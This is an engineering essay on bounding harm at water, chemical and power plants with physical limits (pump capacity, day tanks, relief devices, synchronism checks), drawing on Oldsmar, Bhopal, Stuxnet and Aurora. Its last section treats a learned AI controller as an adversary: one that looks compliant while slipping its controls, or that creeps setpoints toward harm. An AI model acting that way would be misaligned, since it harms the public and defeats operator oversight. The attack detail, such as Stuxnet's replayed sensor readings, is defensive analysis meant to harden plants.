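Even a perfectly reliable relief valve responds only to pressure, but a water treatment plant can harm its customers at normal pressure by adding too much of a chemical it uses every day. The size of the equipment physically limits the overdose, because a pump can inject only as much as its mechanism can move, and a tank can supply only what it holds.

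### The setpoint at Oldsmar

On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setpoint for sodium hydroxide jump on his screen. The plant used this caustic chemical to control acidity. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021) reports that someone had remote access for three to five minutes and that the operator reversed the change immediately. The sheriff said the setpoint had gone from about 100 parts per million to 11,100 (ASCE, *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments*, 2021). Officials told KPBS (2021) that pH sensors would have raised an alarm and that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers.

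The Oldsmar incident may not have been an attack. Al Braithwaite, the city's former manager, said in 2023 that an employee had probably caused the change by mistake, and the FBI told CyberScoop that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion (*Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*). An information-sharing body for water utilities suggested early on that somebody might have meant to enter 110 or 111 but left two zeros from the old value at the end. This would produce 11,000 or 11,100, and news reports have given both figures.

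A physical limit on the dose works the same way whether the bad setpoint comes from an intruder, a typing error or a learned controller. A dose of 11,100 ppm would require 11.1 kilograms of sodium hydroxide per cubic metre of water, or about 15 litres of the common 50% solution. That is 111 times the normal rate of 100 ppm, and it would empty a 30-day stock in six and a half hours. A pump chosen for doses around 100 ppm could probably deliver only a small fraction of that amount. If it normally ran at a fifth of its capacity, for example, it could reach only 500 ppm.

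But 500 ppm of sodium hydroxide is still dangerous. The extra 400 ppm could raise the pH of soft water to about 12, and the recommended maximum for US drinking water is 8.5. For a chemical this strong, the plant also needs a pH meter wired through a relay to the pump's power supply.

### What a pump can deliver

The highest dose follows from three quantities:

maximum dose = pump capacity × solution strength ÷ water flow

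The Connecticut Department of Public Health's *Liquid Chemical Feed System Design and Installation Guidelines* (2007) give small water systems the same formula, rearranged to find the pump size for a chosen dose.

For example, a plant that treats 10,000 cubic metres of water a day might disinfect it with sodium hypochlorite solution containing 125 grams of chlorine per litre. At a normal dose of 2 mg/L, the plant uses 160 litres of solution a day. Pumps with capacities of 320 and 1,600 litres a day can both supply this, but the larger pump could deliver up to 200,000 grams of chlorine a day, or 20 mg/L, while the smaller one could deliver at most 4 mg/L.

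The US limit for chlorine in drinking water is 4 mg/L as an annual average, and the World Health Organization's guideline value is 5 mg/L. Both apply to the chlorine that remains in the water after some of the dose has reacted with impurities. The small pump therefore keeps the plant within both limits at this flow, whatever command the software sends.

The capacity in the formula must be the most the pump can physically deliver. Dosing pumps usually move a fixed volume with each stroke, so their output depends on their speed. If an electronic drive normally runs the motor at 50 hertz but can also run it at 60, the small pump's limit is really 4.8 mg/L. Some modern pumps make the problem much worse. *Chemical Dosing* (2023), a design standard from Western Australia's state water utility, Water Corporation, cites as an advantage of digital pumps their very high turndown ratio, which means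 that one pump can deliver a very wide range of flows. An owner who needs 320 litres a day might buy a pump that can deliver 1,600 and set it lower in software, but an intruder could raise the setting.

Plants often install a second pump of the same size in case the first one breaks. Running both doubles the maximum dose from 4 to 8 mg/L. For fluoride, Seqwater's *Fluoride Storage, Mixing and Dosing Systems* (2022), a standard from a public water supplier in Queensland, Australia, calls for the control system to prevent both pumps from running together. Someone who controls that system could remove the restriction. A hand-operated switch that can connect only one pump at a time to the power supply would be safer.

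### When the water slows down

The formula divides by the water flow, so a pump that is safe at full production can overdose the water when demand falls.

| Water flow (m³ a day) | Highest dose with the 1,600-litre pump | Highest dose with the 320-litre pump |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 mg/L | 4 mg/L |
| 5,000 | 40 mg/L | 8 mg/L |
| 2,500 | 80 mg/L | 16 mg/L |

If the water stops flowing, only the amount of chemical in the tank limits the dose. In one hour, the small pump would inject about 1.7 kilograms of chlorine, enough to bring 50 cubic metres of standing water to 33 mg/L.

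The dosing pump therefore needs a hardwired low-flow cut-off. A mechanical flow switch in the water main could cut the pump's power whenever the flow drops below 8,000 cubic metres a day, which would limit the dose to 5 mg/L. The plant would then need a smaller dosing pump to keep disinfecting at lower flows.

Some official rules require a simpler version. Montana's environmental regulator (Montana DEQ, 2024) requires the fluoride pump's electrical outlet to be wired to the well or service pump, so that the fluoride pump runs only when the other pump does. It also recommends a nonstandard socket, which makes it harder to plug the fluoride pump in elsewhere. This interlock can fail if the main pump is running against a closed valve, because the pumps have power but the water is not moving. The New Jersey Administrative Code addresses this problem in some smaller systems by requiring a no-flow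 switch on each chemical feeder. But a switch that only detects whether water is moving would still allow 16 mg/L at a quarter of the normal flow.

Small plants can avoid the calculation by using a doser driven by the water flow. The water moves a piston that draws in a fixed amount of chemical with each stroke, so the dose stays nearly constant as the flow changes, and dosing stops when the flow stops. A learned controller could not adjust such a doser.

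### How a day tank caps the total

A day tank is a small tank between the bulk store and the dosing pump. Montana DEQ requires one wherever a plant stores liquid chemicals in tanks larger than 55 gallons (208 litres), and says it should hold no more than 30 hours' supply. For the plant with a normal dose of 2 mg/L, that is 200 litres. The same standard recommends space for at least 30 days' supply in bulk, or 4,800 litres. If an intruder ran the pump at full speed with the water flowing normally, the results would be:

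| Pump | Tank feeding it | Dose | Time until the tank is empty | Water affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 litres a day | Bulk, 4,800 litres | 20 mg/L | 3 days | 30,000 m³ |
| 1,600 litres a day | Day tank, 200 litres | 20 mg/L | 3 hours | 1,250 m³ |
| 320 litres a day | Bulk, 4,800 litres | 4 mg/L | 15 days | 150,000 m³ |
| 320 litres a day | Day tank, 200 litres | 4 mg/L | 15 hours | 6,250 m³ |

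The tank limits how much water is overdosed, but the chlorine concentration depends on the pump. With the large pump, the day tank cuts the volume of overdosed water by 96% but leaves its concentration at 20 mg/L. If that water then mixed evenly into a 10,000 cubic metre reservoir of unchlorinated water, the average concentration would be only 2.5 mg/L, although customers between the plant and the reservoir would still receive water at 20 mg/L.

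How much a day tank helps also depends on the chemical. One day at 20 mg/L would hardly change an annual average for chlorine. For chlorine dioxide, a different disinfectant, Montana DEQ sets a maximum of 0.8 mg/L "even for short term exposures", so a day tank would reduce the volume of overdosed water but the water would still exceed the limit. The pump or generator for chlorine dioxide therefore has to be too small to dose above that limit.

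A day tank physically limits dosing only if software cannot refill it. Montana's standard forbids automated filling, although it allows motor-driven transfer pumps with a level switch. Seqwater's fluoride standard has an operator start the transfer from the control screen and calls for a design that prevents a second transfer within 24 hours. An intruder with access to that screen might start a transfer, and might also remove the 24-hour rule if it is part of the control program. A spring-loaded button beside the tank that someone has to hold down during filling would prevent this.

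Seqwater prefers not to use a physical day tank for its most concentrated fluoride chemical, because one needs another pump, more valves and instruments, and an operator's attention every day. Its "electronic day tank" instead draws directly from bulk storage and stops the pump if the storage level falls faster than it would at maximum daily production. It also checks the daily totals from two chemical flow meters and the fluoride level in the treated water. The electronic version may well protect better against a failed sensor, because it compares several measurements and can stop an overdose before a physical tank would have run dry. But where the plant's controller calculates the totals and stops the pump, an intruder who rewrites its program can draw on the whole bulk tank.

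### What the design standards limit

Most design standards were written to keep plants from running short of chemicals. New Jersey's rules for community systems, *Chemical handling and chemical feed systems*, call for feeders with at least enough capacity to supply all the chemical the water needs. Seqwater's *Liquid Chemical Storage and Dosing Systems* (2025), which covers chemicals such as hypochlorite and sodium hydroxide, gives preference to dosing straight from bulk tanks. Where a separate dosing tank is necessary, it should hold at least 12 hours' supply. In Connecticut, small groundwater systems generally have tanks that hold enough solution for a week.

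Seqwater's fluoride standard is stricter. It calls for pumps with a capacity "as close as practicable" to the highest flow the plant needs, to reduce the risk of overdosing. The difference makes sense because stopping chlorine can expose people to disease, while a plant can stop adding fluoride for a week without putting anyone in danger. Designers can therefore choose a small fluoride pump and let every interlock stop it.

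A common rule about how slowly chemical pumps may run also limits overdosing. Montana requires the pumps to operate at no less than 20% of their range, and Justia's *Section 58.01.08.531* shows that Idaho has the same rule, probably because pumps tend to be inaccurate near the bottom of their range. A pump that always runs at 20% or more of its capacity can deliver at most five times the current dose at the same water flow. For fluoride, five times the recommended US level of 0.7 mg/L is 3.5 mg/L, just below the legal limit of 4 mg/L. For sodium hydroxide at 100 ppm, five times the dose is the dangerous 500 ppm calculated earlier.

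An exception to the rule weakens this protection for pumps with two independent adjustments, such as stroke length and stroke rate. Such a pump may run at 10% of its maximum, which makes a tenfold overdose possible. If software controls only the rate and a technician must turn a knob on the pump to change the stroke length, the plant can keep a tighter limit by locking the knob at a short stroke.

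None of these limits works if the chemical can flow without being pumped. If the pressure in the water main drops below that in the chemical line, the main can draw solution through an idle pump, whatever the pump's capacity. *Title 35* of the Illinois Administrative Code requires feeders to discharge at a point of positive pressure, have vacuum relief, or have an air gap or anti-siphon device. The rule's stated aim is to prevent chemicals from being "siphoned or overfed", but these measures prevent only siphoning and would not stop a pump from running too fast. The Wisconsin Administrative Code requires both positive pressure and an anti-siphon device, or another effective method. Spring-operated valves can prevent siphoning without software.

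### Less reserve and more refilling

A pump limited to 4 mg/L of chlorine leaves little margin when raw water is poor. After a storm, a river may carry so much organic matter that it uses up 5 mg/L of chlorine before any remains to kill germs. A plant with only the small pump would then have to reduce its output or stop. US rules let plants exceed the usual chlorine limit for as long as necessary to deal with contamination after events such as a broken main, but this plant could not do so.

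The owner can recover most of this reserve by keeping the 1,600-litre pump on site but disconnected. In an emergency, a technician would carry it to the dosing line and plug it in. This takes perhaps an hour at a staffed plant, but much longer at a remote site, where the nearest technician may already be dealing with the same storm. Such a site may need the larger pump permanently installed behind a locked power switch, with a rule about who may turn the key and when to turn it back.

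Refilling is a more regular burden, because the 200-litre day tank needs it every day, whereas the bulk tank can run for a month. For a small system that an operator visits once a week, a week's supply is a reasonable compromise. At a dose of 2 mg/L, that is 1,120 litres, which the small pump would take three and a half days to empty at full speed. A tank that size only loosely limits the total amount of chemical that can be dosed, so the pump size matters more.

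### Too little chemical

An upper limit on the pump does not prevent an intruder from turning it off. It also does not prevent a learned controller from dosing too little, which may be the more likely mistake. Water Corporation's standard calls for adjusting the dose to the water flow and then correcting it with analyser readings, ideally within three minutes. Several of the corporation's plants also use optical measurements to adjust the dose in advance. A learned controller could take over these corrections and predict how much chlorine the incoming water will need. However, if its score rewards low chemical use, training will push it towards the smallest dose that still seems safe, and a 4 mg/L ceiling would not prevent this.

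A plant can protect against both underdosing and overdosing by splitting the dose between two pumps. For example, a fixed-speed pump with no connection to the control system could deliver 80 litres a day whenever the service pump is running, which supplies 1 mg/L at the full flow of 10,000 cubic metres a day. A second pump, controlled by the AI, could add up to 240 litres a day, or another 3 mg/L at full flow. A flow switch disconnects the second pump below 8,000 cubic metres a day, and another disconnects the first below 2,000. The dose then stays between 1 and 5 mg/L at every flow from 2,000 to 10,000 cubic metres a day, as long as the equipment works.

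Each pump needs its own tank, or the AI could run the second pump at full speed and use up the solution the first one needs. The fixed pump also prevents fine control at low flow. At 2,500 cubic metres a day, it supplies 4 mg/L even if the water needs less, and customers may complain about the taste. A dose of 1 mg/L is enough only for fairly clean water. If impurities would use up 2 mg/L, the fixed dose leaves no chlorine for disinfection.

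For dirtier water, the plant needs a chlorine analyser that can stop the supply when the chlorine level is too low. Stopping the supply is also dangerous, because a town without mains pressure cannot fight fires and polluted groundwater can leak into the pipes. A reservoir holding a day's treated water gives operators time to fix the dosing before they have to decide whether to stop the supply.

### Cyber-informed engineering at water utilities

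Idaho has gone furthest in encouraging such designs, by offering bonus points in its grants for water systems. Water Online's *Securing Water Systems Against Cyber-Threats* (2025), a news release from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that 45% of the communities that answered the state's 2024 call for letters of interest would include CIE in their proposals. This is a sign of interest, but a proposal can earn points for many things other than a smaller pump. Most of Idaho's hundreds of community systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and the consulting engineers who design them will largely decide what gets built.

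Older equipment has helped some utilities keep operating during attacks. In November 2023, a group calling itself Cyber Av3ngers shut down part of the water system in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff kept the water flowing by running the system by hand. Water Online warns that this advantage is temporary, because utilities are replacing analog equipment with networked controls.

Andrew Ohrt of the engineering firm West Yost, the first company to license Idaho's consequence-based method, notes that utilities mostly replace parts and seldom build entire new systems. He estimates that 80% of the necessary changes are relatively straightforward. Pump size is probably among the easiest to change, since a worn-out dosing pump needs replacing anyway and a smaller one is unlikely to cost more. But a replacement can also remove a limit if the new pump is a digital model with five times the old one's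 capacity.

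## Harms that relief devices and interlocks cannot bound

A small dosing pump protects a town because the harm grows with the amount of chemical added, which the pump's size limits. In some accidents, however, the protective device works and people still die, or the damage builds up without reaching the point where a device would act. Another physical change to the plant often helps in these cases, but occasionally operators can only detect the harm and recover from it.

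### When the discharge does the harm

Early on 3 December 1984, a relief valve opened on a storage tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank held methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid, and a cloud of MIC gas drifted over nearby housing, according to HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*. The official death toll was 2,153, and IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database* mentions unofficial estimates above 16,000.

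According to ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, about 500 litres of water had got into the tank, which contained 42 tonnes of MIC. Water reacts with MIC and gives off heat. Half a tonne of water can react with only a few tonnes of MIC, but the heat boiled much of the rest and started further reactions in it. The pressure rose above the relief valve's setting of 2.76 bar, and about 40 tonnes of vapour escaped.

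The designers routed the valve's outlet to a scrubber, a tower where caustic soda would neutralise the gas, and then to a flare that would burn the remainder. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) reports that the scrubber was inactive, the flare was out of service because of pipe corrosion, and staff had moved the tank's refrigeration to another part of the plant. The Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal* adds that the plant had an empty spare tank for contaminated MIC.

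Bhopal Medical Appeal (2019) later applied layer of protection analysis to the tank. The relief valve would normally be assumed to fail once in 100 demands, but the analysis gives it no credit until someone has calculated that the scrubber and flare could handle the flow. If 40 tonnes escaped over two hours, for example, the scrubber and flare would have had to handle 20 tonnes an hour.

A Security PHA Review could easily miss this problem, because a team that finds a spring relief valve among the safeguards may decide that an intruder cannot defeat it and move on to the next scenario. But refrigeration, scrubber pumps and flare ignition often depend on software. An intruder could turn them off, start the reaction and let the valve release the gas. A team should therefore credit such a valve only if the equipment that treats its discharge is also out of the intruder's reach.

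The most dependable remedy is to keep less of the toxic material. MIC was an intermediate, so a plant could make it in small amounts and use it almost at once. With one tonne on site instead of 42, a complete release would be 42 times smaller, whatever the software did. But a breakdown in one half of the plant would soon stop the other half.

If the stock must stay large, a raised tank of caustic soda could feed the scrubber by gravity, through a valve that the gas pressure itself opens. A vessel strong enough to contain the whole reaction would release nothing, but is realistic mainly for small quantities.

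### When the reaction is too fast for the relief device

On 19 December 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, a small manufacturer of a petrol additive in Jacksonville, Florida. The explosion killed four people and injured 32. The US Chemical Safety Board's report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), attributes it to insufficient cooling. City water boiling in a jacket around the reactor carried away the heat, and a single faulty valve or blocked pipe could stop the cooling.

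The board's laboratory tests revealed two reactions. The intended one started at about 177°C. Above 199°C, the sodium in the mixture also reacted with the solvent, and the pressure in the test cell rose by about 2,200 bar a minute. At that rate, the pressure in the reactor would have risen from 28 bar, where its rupture disc was set to burst, to its rated limit of 41 bar in less than 0.4 seconds.

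CSB concluded that a relief device set at 28 bar, whatever its size, would probably not have saved the reactor once the second reaction began. The existing 4-inch disc would probably have been enough if set at 5 bar, because it would have burst during the first reaction and the boiling liquid would have carried away heat and reactants. However, T2 used the same reactor for two later production steps, so a 5-bar disc would have been practical only if those steps also stayed well below 5 bar.

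Boiling also makes a relief device harder to size. When a liquid boils throughout, bubbles make it swell, and liquid and gas enter the outlet together (two-phase flow). The liquid blocks part of the opening and slows the mixture down, so an outlet sized for gas alone may be much too small. According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, the sizing methods in API 520, a widely used American standard, are based on steady flow, but a runaway reaction is far from steady.

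A relief system can work as designed and still be too small to prevent an explosion, as happened in November 2024 at a caramel colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky. A vent valve on a reactor failed in the closed position, the temperature and pressure rose, and the sugar began to decompose rapidly into gas. According to the CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), the rupture disc and the relief valve behind it functioned as designed at about 5 bar. The pressure still reached 16 bar, more than three times the reactor's limit, and the explosion killed two people.

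The relief system needed to be four times larger, although the board's calculations show that the 4-inch disc would have been enough without the relief valve behind it. A relief valve has the advantage of closing again after venting, but this one made the opening too narrow.

The vent valve at Louisville failed by accident, but an intruder or a learned controller could close such a valve with an ordinary command. People could still have escaped. The plant's procedures required them to evacuate if the reactor exceeded its safe limits, but CSB found that staff had little training on those limits and no alarm that sounded when the reactor exceeded them. The two employees who died were in a control room 12 metres from the reactor.

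### Why attackers can exceed the design basis

Engineers size a relief device for the most demanding scenario on a list, known as its design basis. According to *Seven Deadly Sins*, Flower and Wills's guide to common mistakes in relief design, the American Petroleum Institute's standard API 521 offers 17 common causes of excessive or insufficient pressure as a starting point for that list. Under the standard's "double jeopardy" rule, two unrelated causes occurring at the same time are not a basis for design, although owners may choose to consider them when the consequences would be severe.

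Flower and Wills consider this rule dangerous because engineers often use it to dismiss realistic accidents. For example, a tank might overflow only if its level switch fails and too much liquid arrives. The switch may have failed months earlier without anyone noticing, so the overflow would require only one new event, the extra liquid, rather than two at the same time.

An attacker can also cause several failures at once, as in the earlier example of two compressors that together overwhelm a relief valve. Langner (2017), a specialist in industrial security, considers this the logical way to attack a plant designed for single failures.

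The existing rule may already allow for this, because it treats causes as unrelated only if there is no process, mechanical or electrical link between them. Two inlet valves that receive commands from one controller arguably have such a link, so engineers could size the relief valve for both without waiting for a new standard. With ten inlets, a large enough relief valve might be impractical. Fitting each inlet pipe with a steel plate that has a small hole in it would then limit the total flow, however far the valves opened.

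Adding one ingredient gradually often helps limit a runaway reaction. T2's workers loaded all the sodium at the start, so the operator could not stop the reaction by shutting off a feed. If a small pump adds an ingredient over several hours and the ingredient reacts on arrival, the pump's capacity limits the rate of heating, much as it limits the dose in a water plant. But the reactor has to stay warm enough to use up the ingredient. An intruder who cooled the reactor first could let the ingredient accumulate and then heat the whole mixture.

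Smaller reactors are also easier to cool. T2's chemist developed the process in a one-litre vessel, and the production reactor held about 9,300 litres. If two vessels of those sizes have the same shape, the larger one has about 1/21 as much cooling surface per litre.

### Damage below the trip point

Equipment can also wear out without triggering a relief valve or a trip. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses two attacks in Stuxnet, the malware that targeted uranium enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Both attacks stressed the rotors, which normally spin at 63,000 rpm.

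The later attack first raised the speed to 84,600 rpm for 15 minutes, which would increase the force on a rotor by about 80%. A month later, it slowed the rotors to 120 rpm and brought them back to normal speed, which took 50 minutes. A hardwired overspeed trip at 110% of normal speed would have stopped the first manoeuvre but not the second, because the second never took the rotors above normal speed. However, as the rotors slowed down and sped up, they passed through critical speeds at which they vibrate, and a rotor can break each time it passes through one. Ordinary starts and stops carry the same risk, so a simple speed limit could not have distinguished the attack from normal use.

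The earlier attack raised the gas pressure. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes how the malware closed the valves around 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a group while gas kept flowing into the others. These valves normally protect the plant by isolating a centrifuge that is about to crash. The attack ended if the pressure near the inlet reached five times its normal value.

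An ordinary spring relief valve would not have stopped this attack. The gas turns solid at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 bar, far below atmospheric pressure, so a valve that opened to the air would have stayed shut. Natanz could release excess gas into an evacuated system instead, but software controlled the valves leading to it. Langner thinks the malware kept those valves closed by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors.

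In his view, the attackers chose to shorten the rotors' lives and leave the Iranian engineers puzzled by the failures rather than destroy hundreds of centrifuges at once. The amount of damage is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* considers the malware a possible cause of many failures in a short period, but mechanical and operational problems could also have caused some of them.

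Slow damage can affect much simpler equipment, including the pressure vessel from earlier sections. Suppose its welds can withstand 10,000 swings between 4 and 8.9 bar. At one swing a day, they would last 27 years. An intruder who caused a swing every ten minutes would wear them out in 69 days without the pressure ever reaching the 9-bar alarm. GE describes a similar danger for turbine shafts, which a major electrical disturbance can put through many damaging cycles before the vibration dies away.

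Making the vessel's wall 25% thicker would roughly double the life of typical welds, but under this attack they would still last only about four and a half months. Corrosion can also leave the relief valve set too high for the vessel. If an intruder reduces the dose of a chemical that prevents rust, the steel gradually thins. The valve still opens at 10 bar, but the vessel may no longer withstand that pressure.

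For this kind of harm, a plant depends heavily on detection. A mechanical counter connected to a pressure switch would show 144 pressure swings a day instead of one, and inspectors can measure the thickness of the steel. These checks must not pass through the compromised controller. During its pressure attack, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the operators. Langner suggests that staff might have heard the later speed changes if they had taken off their ear protection. A learned controller could also cause slow damage if its score did not include wear.

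### Ordinary actions at the wrong time

Opening or closing an electrical breaker is routine. In the Aurora test at Idaho National Laboratory, though, researchers repeatedly disconnected a generator from the grid and reconnected it out of step, and the mechanical stress eventually damaged it, according to EPRI. The Department of Homeland Security released a video of the test in 2007.

The voltages of the generator and the grid both rise and fall in waves, 60 times a second in the United States. If both have the same size V, but one is ahead of the other by some angle, the greatest voltage across the open breaker is:

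2 × V × sin(angle ÷ 2)

The difference is zero when the waves coincide, V when they are 60 degrees apart, and twice V at 180 degrees. Suppose the disconnected generator speeds up to 61 cycles a second. It gains one full cycle on the grid every second, so it is 60 degrees ahead after a sixth of a second and 180 degrees after half a second. If the breaker closes at that point, the grid pulls the heavy rotor violently back into step. An overspeed trip set at 110% would not act, because the generator is running less than 2% too fast.

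An interlock can prevent this, but it has to compare the two waves. Power engineers use synchronism-check relays for this, as Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* points out. The relay blocks the breaker from closing until the waves almost coincide. However, a relay on the generator's own breaker does not help if the intruder operates another breaker further along the line. Every breaker that could separate the generator from the grid needs a similar check, or a fixed delay that gives the generator's protection time to disconnect it.

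The relay also needs an independent measurement. At the Canadian utility BC Hydro, staff connected a generator 180 degrees out of step without realising it. Nagpal, Gu and colleagues, in *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro*, traced the mistake to a wiring error that inverted a voltage signal. The automatic synchroniser, the operators' display and the check relay all used that signal, so the relay could not catch the error. IEEE PSRC, a committee of electrical engineers, has noted an increasing number of out-of-step connections that damaged generators and transformers, so there is good reason to improve these interlocks even apart from the risk of attack.

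A slower valve can prevent a similar problem in pipes. If water is flowing at 2 metres a second through a pipe 3 kilometres long and a valve at the end slams shut, the pressure there jumps by about 24 bar. Closing the valve at a steady rate over 50 seconds limits the increase to about 2.4 bar. A gearbox can set this minimum closing time mechanically, so no software command can shorten it. But the valve will also close slowly when the pipe has burst and operators need to stop the flow quickly.

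### When shutting down is the harm

Many protective devices work by stopping a process, which is a poor solution when people depend on that process. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply after many generators disconnected as protection against high voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, describes three large losses of generation within about 20 seconds: 355 megawatts near Granada, 727 near Badajoz and 928 across several provinces.

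Many of these generators had been helping to keep the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher for the others, as Power Magazine explains. The grid's automatic defences disconnected customers, which helps when there is too little generation but could not stop the voltage from rising. Digital Substation reports that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, and that at least ten of the generator disconnections did not comply with the rules.

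The panel attributed the blackout to several interacting technical factors, including poor voltage control. An intruder who could raise the voltage might start a similar cascade, which the protective relays would continue by tripping. Replacing those relays with non-programmable ones would not solve the problem. If the new relays' thresholds were too low, someone would have to correct each one by hand.

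Better measures include equipment that can tolerate higher voltages, a wider gap between the normal voltage limit and the trip point, and staggered trip delays so that generators do not all disconnect together. ENTSO-E found that the gap in Spain was too small. After a complete blackout, some power stations must be able to start without electricity from the grid, and the panel recommends testing this ability.

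A plant can guarantee a minimum supply of cooling and water. A valve on a reactor's cooling line can open automatically if its power fails, but an intruder could still command it to close. A small bypass pipe without a valve would keep some water flowing even with the valve closed, much as the fixed-speed pump prevents underdosing in a water plant. A raised tank can provide cooling water if the pumps stop. However, the bypass may carry too little water for an emergency, and the tank eventually runs dry.

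### When software can operate the safety device

Some relief valves can open on command as well as under pressure. *Analytic Solutions to Determining Cyber Threat Risk* (Hahn, 2026) describes attacks that Sandia National Laboratories simulated on Asherah, a computer model of a nuclear power plant developed at the University of São Paulo. An attacker could cause harm by opening the relief valve on the pressuriser, the vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, because coolant can escape through the open valve.

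In the simulation, adding a rupture disc in line with the valve stopped an attack that consisted of a single command to open the valve. While the disc is intact, opening the valve releases nothing. If the actual pressure becomes too high, the disc bursts and the valve can relieve it.

Hahn acknowledges that the inexpensive change may not meet the plant's operating needs. One likely problem is that operators could no longer use the valve for small pressure rises without bursting the disc. A burst disc would stay open until someone replaced it, and the valve would again be the only barrier. An intruder might exploit this by raising the pressure with the pressuriser's heaters until the disc burst, then holding the valve open.

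Such sequences are difficult to test. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five actions from a list of 100, even without considering their timing. If each simulation took one minute, a single computer would need about 143 years to run them all. Sandia's software therefore starts with single actions, then looks further into the ones that disturb the plant most. This is a sensible way to save time, but it could miss actions that are dangerous only in combination, such as opening and reclosing a breaker in the Aurora test.

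A more robust design might pair a spring valve that has no remote control, for protection against dangerous pressure, with a smaller controllable valve for routine adjustments. If the smaller valve cannot release water faster than the plant's ordinary pumps can replace it, opening it would not drain the reactor while those pumps are running. An intruder might stop the pumps too, so operators would still need a way to close the line by hand.

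| Harm | Case | Physical measures that help | Detection and recovery still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relief device releases something toxic | Bhopal | Smaller stocks, a stronger vessel, a scrubber that works without software | Gas alarms and evacuation |
| The reaction is too fast or too large for the relief device | T2 and Louisville | Gradual feeding, smaller batches, earlier or larger relief | Temperature alarms and evacuation |
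| Equipment wears out below every trip point | Stuxnet | Thicker steel, which only delays failure | Independent instruments, inspections and spare parts |
| Ordinary actions happen at the wrong time | Aurora | Synchronism checks with their own measurements, fixed delays, slower valves | Records of each operation and spare equipment |
| Shutting down is itself the harm | Iberian blackout | Wider trip margins, minimum flows, stored water | Manual operation and a tested restart plan |
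| An intruder operates the safety device | Asherah | A spring valve without remote control, a small controllable valve, sometimes a rupture disc | Leak detection and a valve that staff can close by hand |

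## Treating the learned controller as the adversary

A learned controller may already have permission to close a reactor's vent valve and to reconnect a generator out of step, while an intruder would have to break into the plant first. What would CCE recommend if the trained policy took the attacker's place?

Nobody appears to have published such an analysis. The closest argument is in *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* (2026), an essay by Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation. He warns that a compromised AI could carry out an attack by moving setpoints in small steps that each look reasonable. He wants shutdown logic and trip settings kept outside its authority, but he does not work through CCE's phases. *Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, by researchers from Georgia Tech and Idaho National Laboratory, examines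 threats to machine learning in nuclear plants and so treats the software mainly as a target. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a different hazard analysis, STPA, to AI systems in general. One of its scenarios is an AI that appears compliant while acting independently of its controls. The analysis below therefore extends Idaho's method, and nobody has tried it on a real plant.

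### The four phases with a policy in the attacker's place

Suppose a learned policy operates the inlet valve of the pressure vessel from earlier sections. It largely matches the attacker described in Phase 1, because it already controls the valve and has learned from data how the pressure responds.

The learned controller is weaker than Idaho's attacker in that it can use only the outputs engineers have connected, and it cannot make physical changes such as tightening a spring. Koelemij makes a similar distinction between an AI's capability and its authority, meaning what it is allowed to change. The team should therefore begin by listing everything the controller can write to, including settings that affect the plant indirectly, such as alarm priorities and maintenance dates. An event stays on the team's list of events if some combination of these outputs could cause it.

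In Phase 2, the System Description needs new entries for the score used in training, the training data, the simulator, and the accounts that can install a new version of the controller. Any of these can be trusted without having been verified. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, found an example in sbsim, a simulator of a real office building in California. The learning algorithm discounted future scores by a factor of 0.99 for each five-minute step, but the simulator also applied a factor of 0.9. The combined factor of 0.891 cut the effective planning horizon from 8.3 hours to 46 minutes.

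A penalty 8.3 hours ahead would count for 37% of its value with the intended discount factor, but counts for about 0.001% with the actual one. Correcting the setting hardly changed the office's energy bill, but the same mistake in a chemical plant could produce a policy that ignores any hazard that takes a shift to develop.

Phase 3 changes the most. The early warnings that Freeman and colleagues suggest watching for, such as interest in an obscure drawing, do not appear before a policy issues a bad command, because the owner has already given the policy its data and access. The remaining signs are in the process itself, such as a pressure moving slowly towards its limit, and they may appear only minutes before the harm. Detection is therefore less useful than against a human attacker, which makes protection that needs no warning more important.

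Engineers can also train a second policy in the simulator, with the same outputs as the production policy, and score it on how high it drives the vessel's pressure. They cannot run this test on an intruder. If the second policy cannot exceed the rated pressure with the relief valve and interlock in the model, that is good evidence that no policy with those outputs can. The result holds whatever the production policy's objective is, but it depends on an accurate simulator and a training run that finds the worst sequence of commands.

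Phase 4 needs no change, because a float switch works the same way whether the command to overfill the tank came from a stolen account or a neural network.

### Where the comparison fails

CCE assumes a determined attacker who looks for the rare combination of actions that destroys equipment. A learned policy does not have that aim unless someone gave it one, and most of its commands will be sensible. The assumption is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often a policy will cause trouble, but it is still useful for deciding what the plant must withstand.

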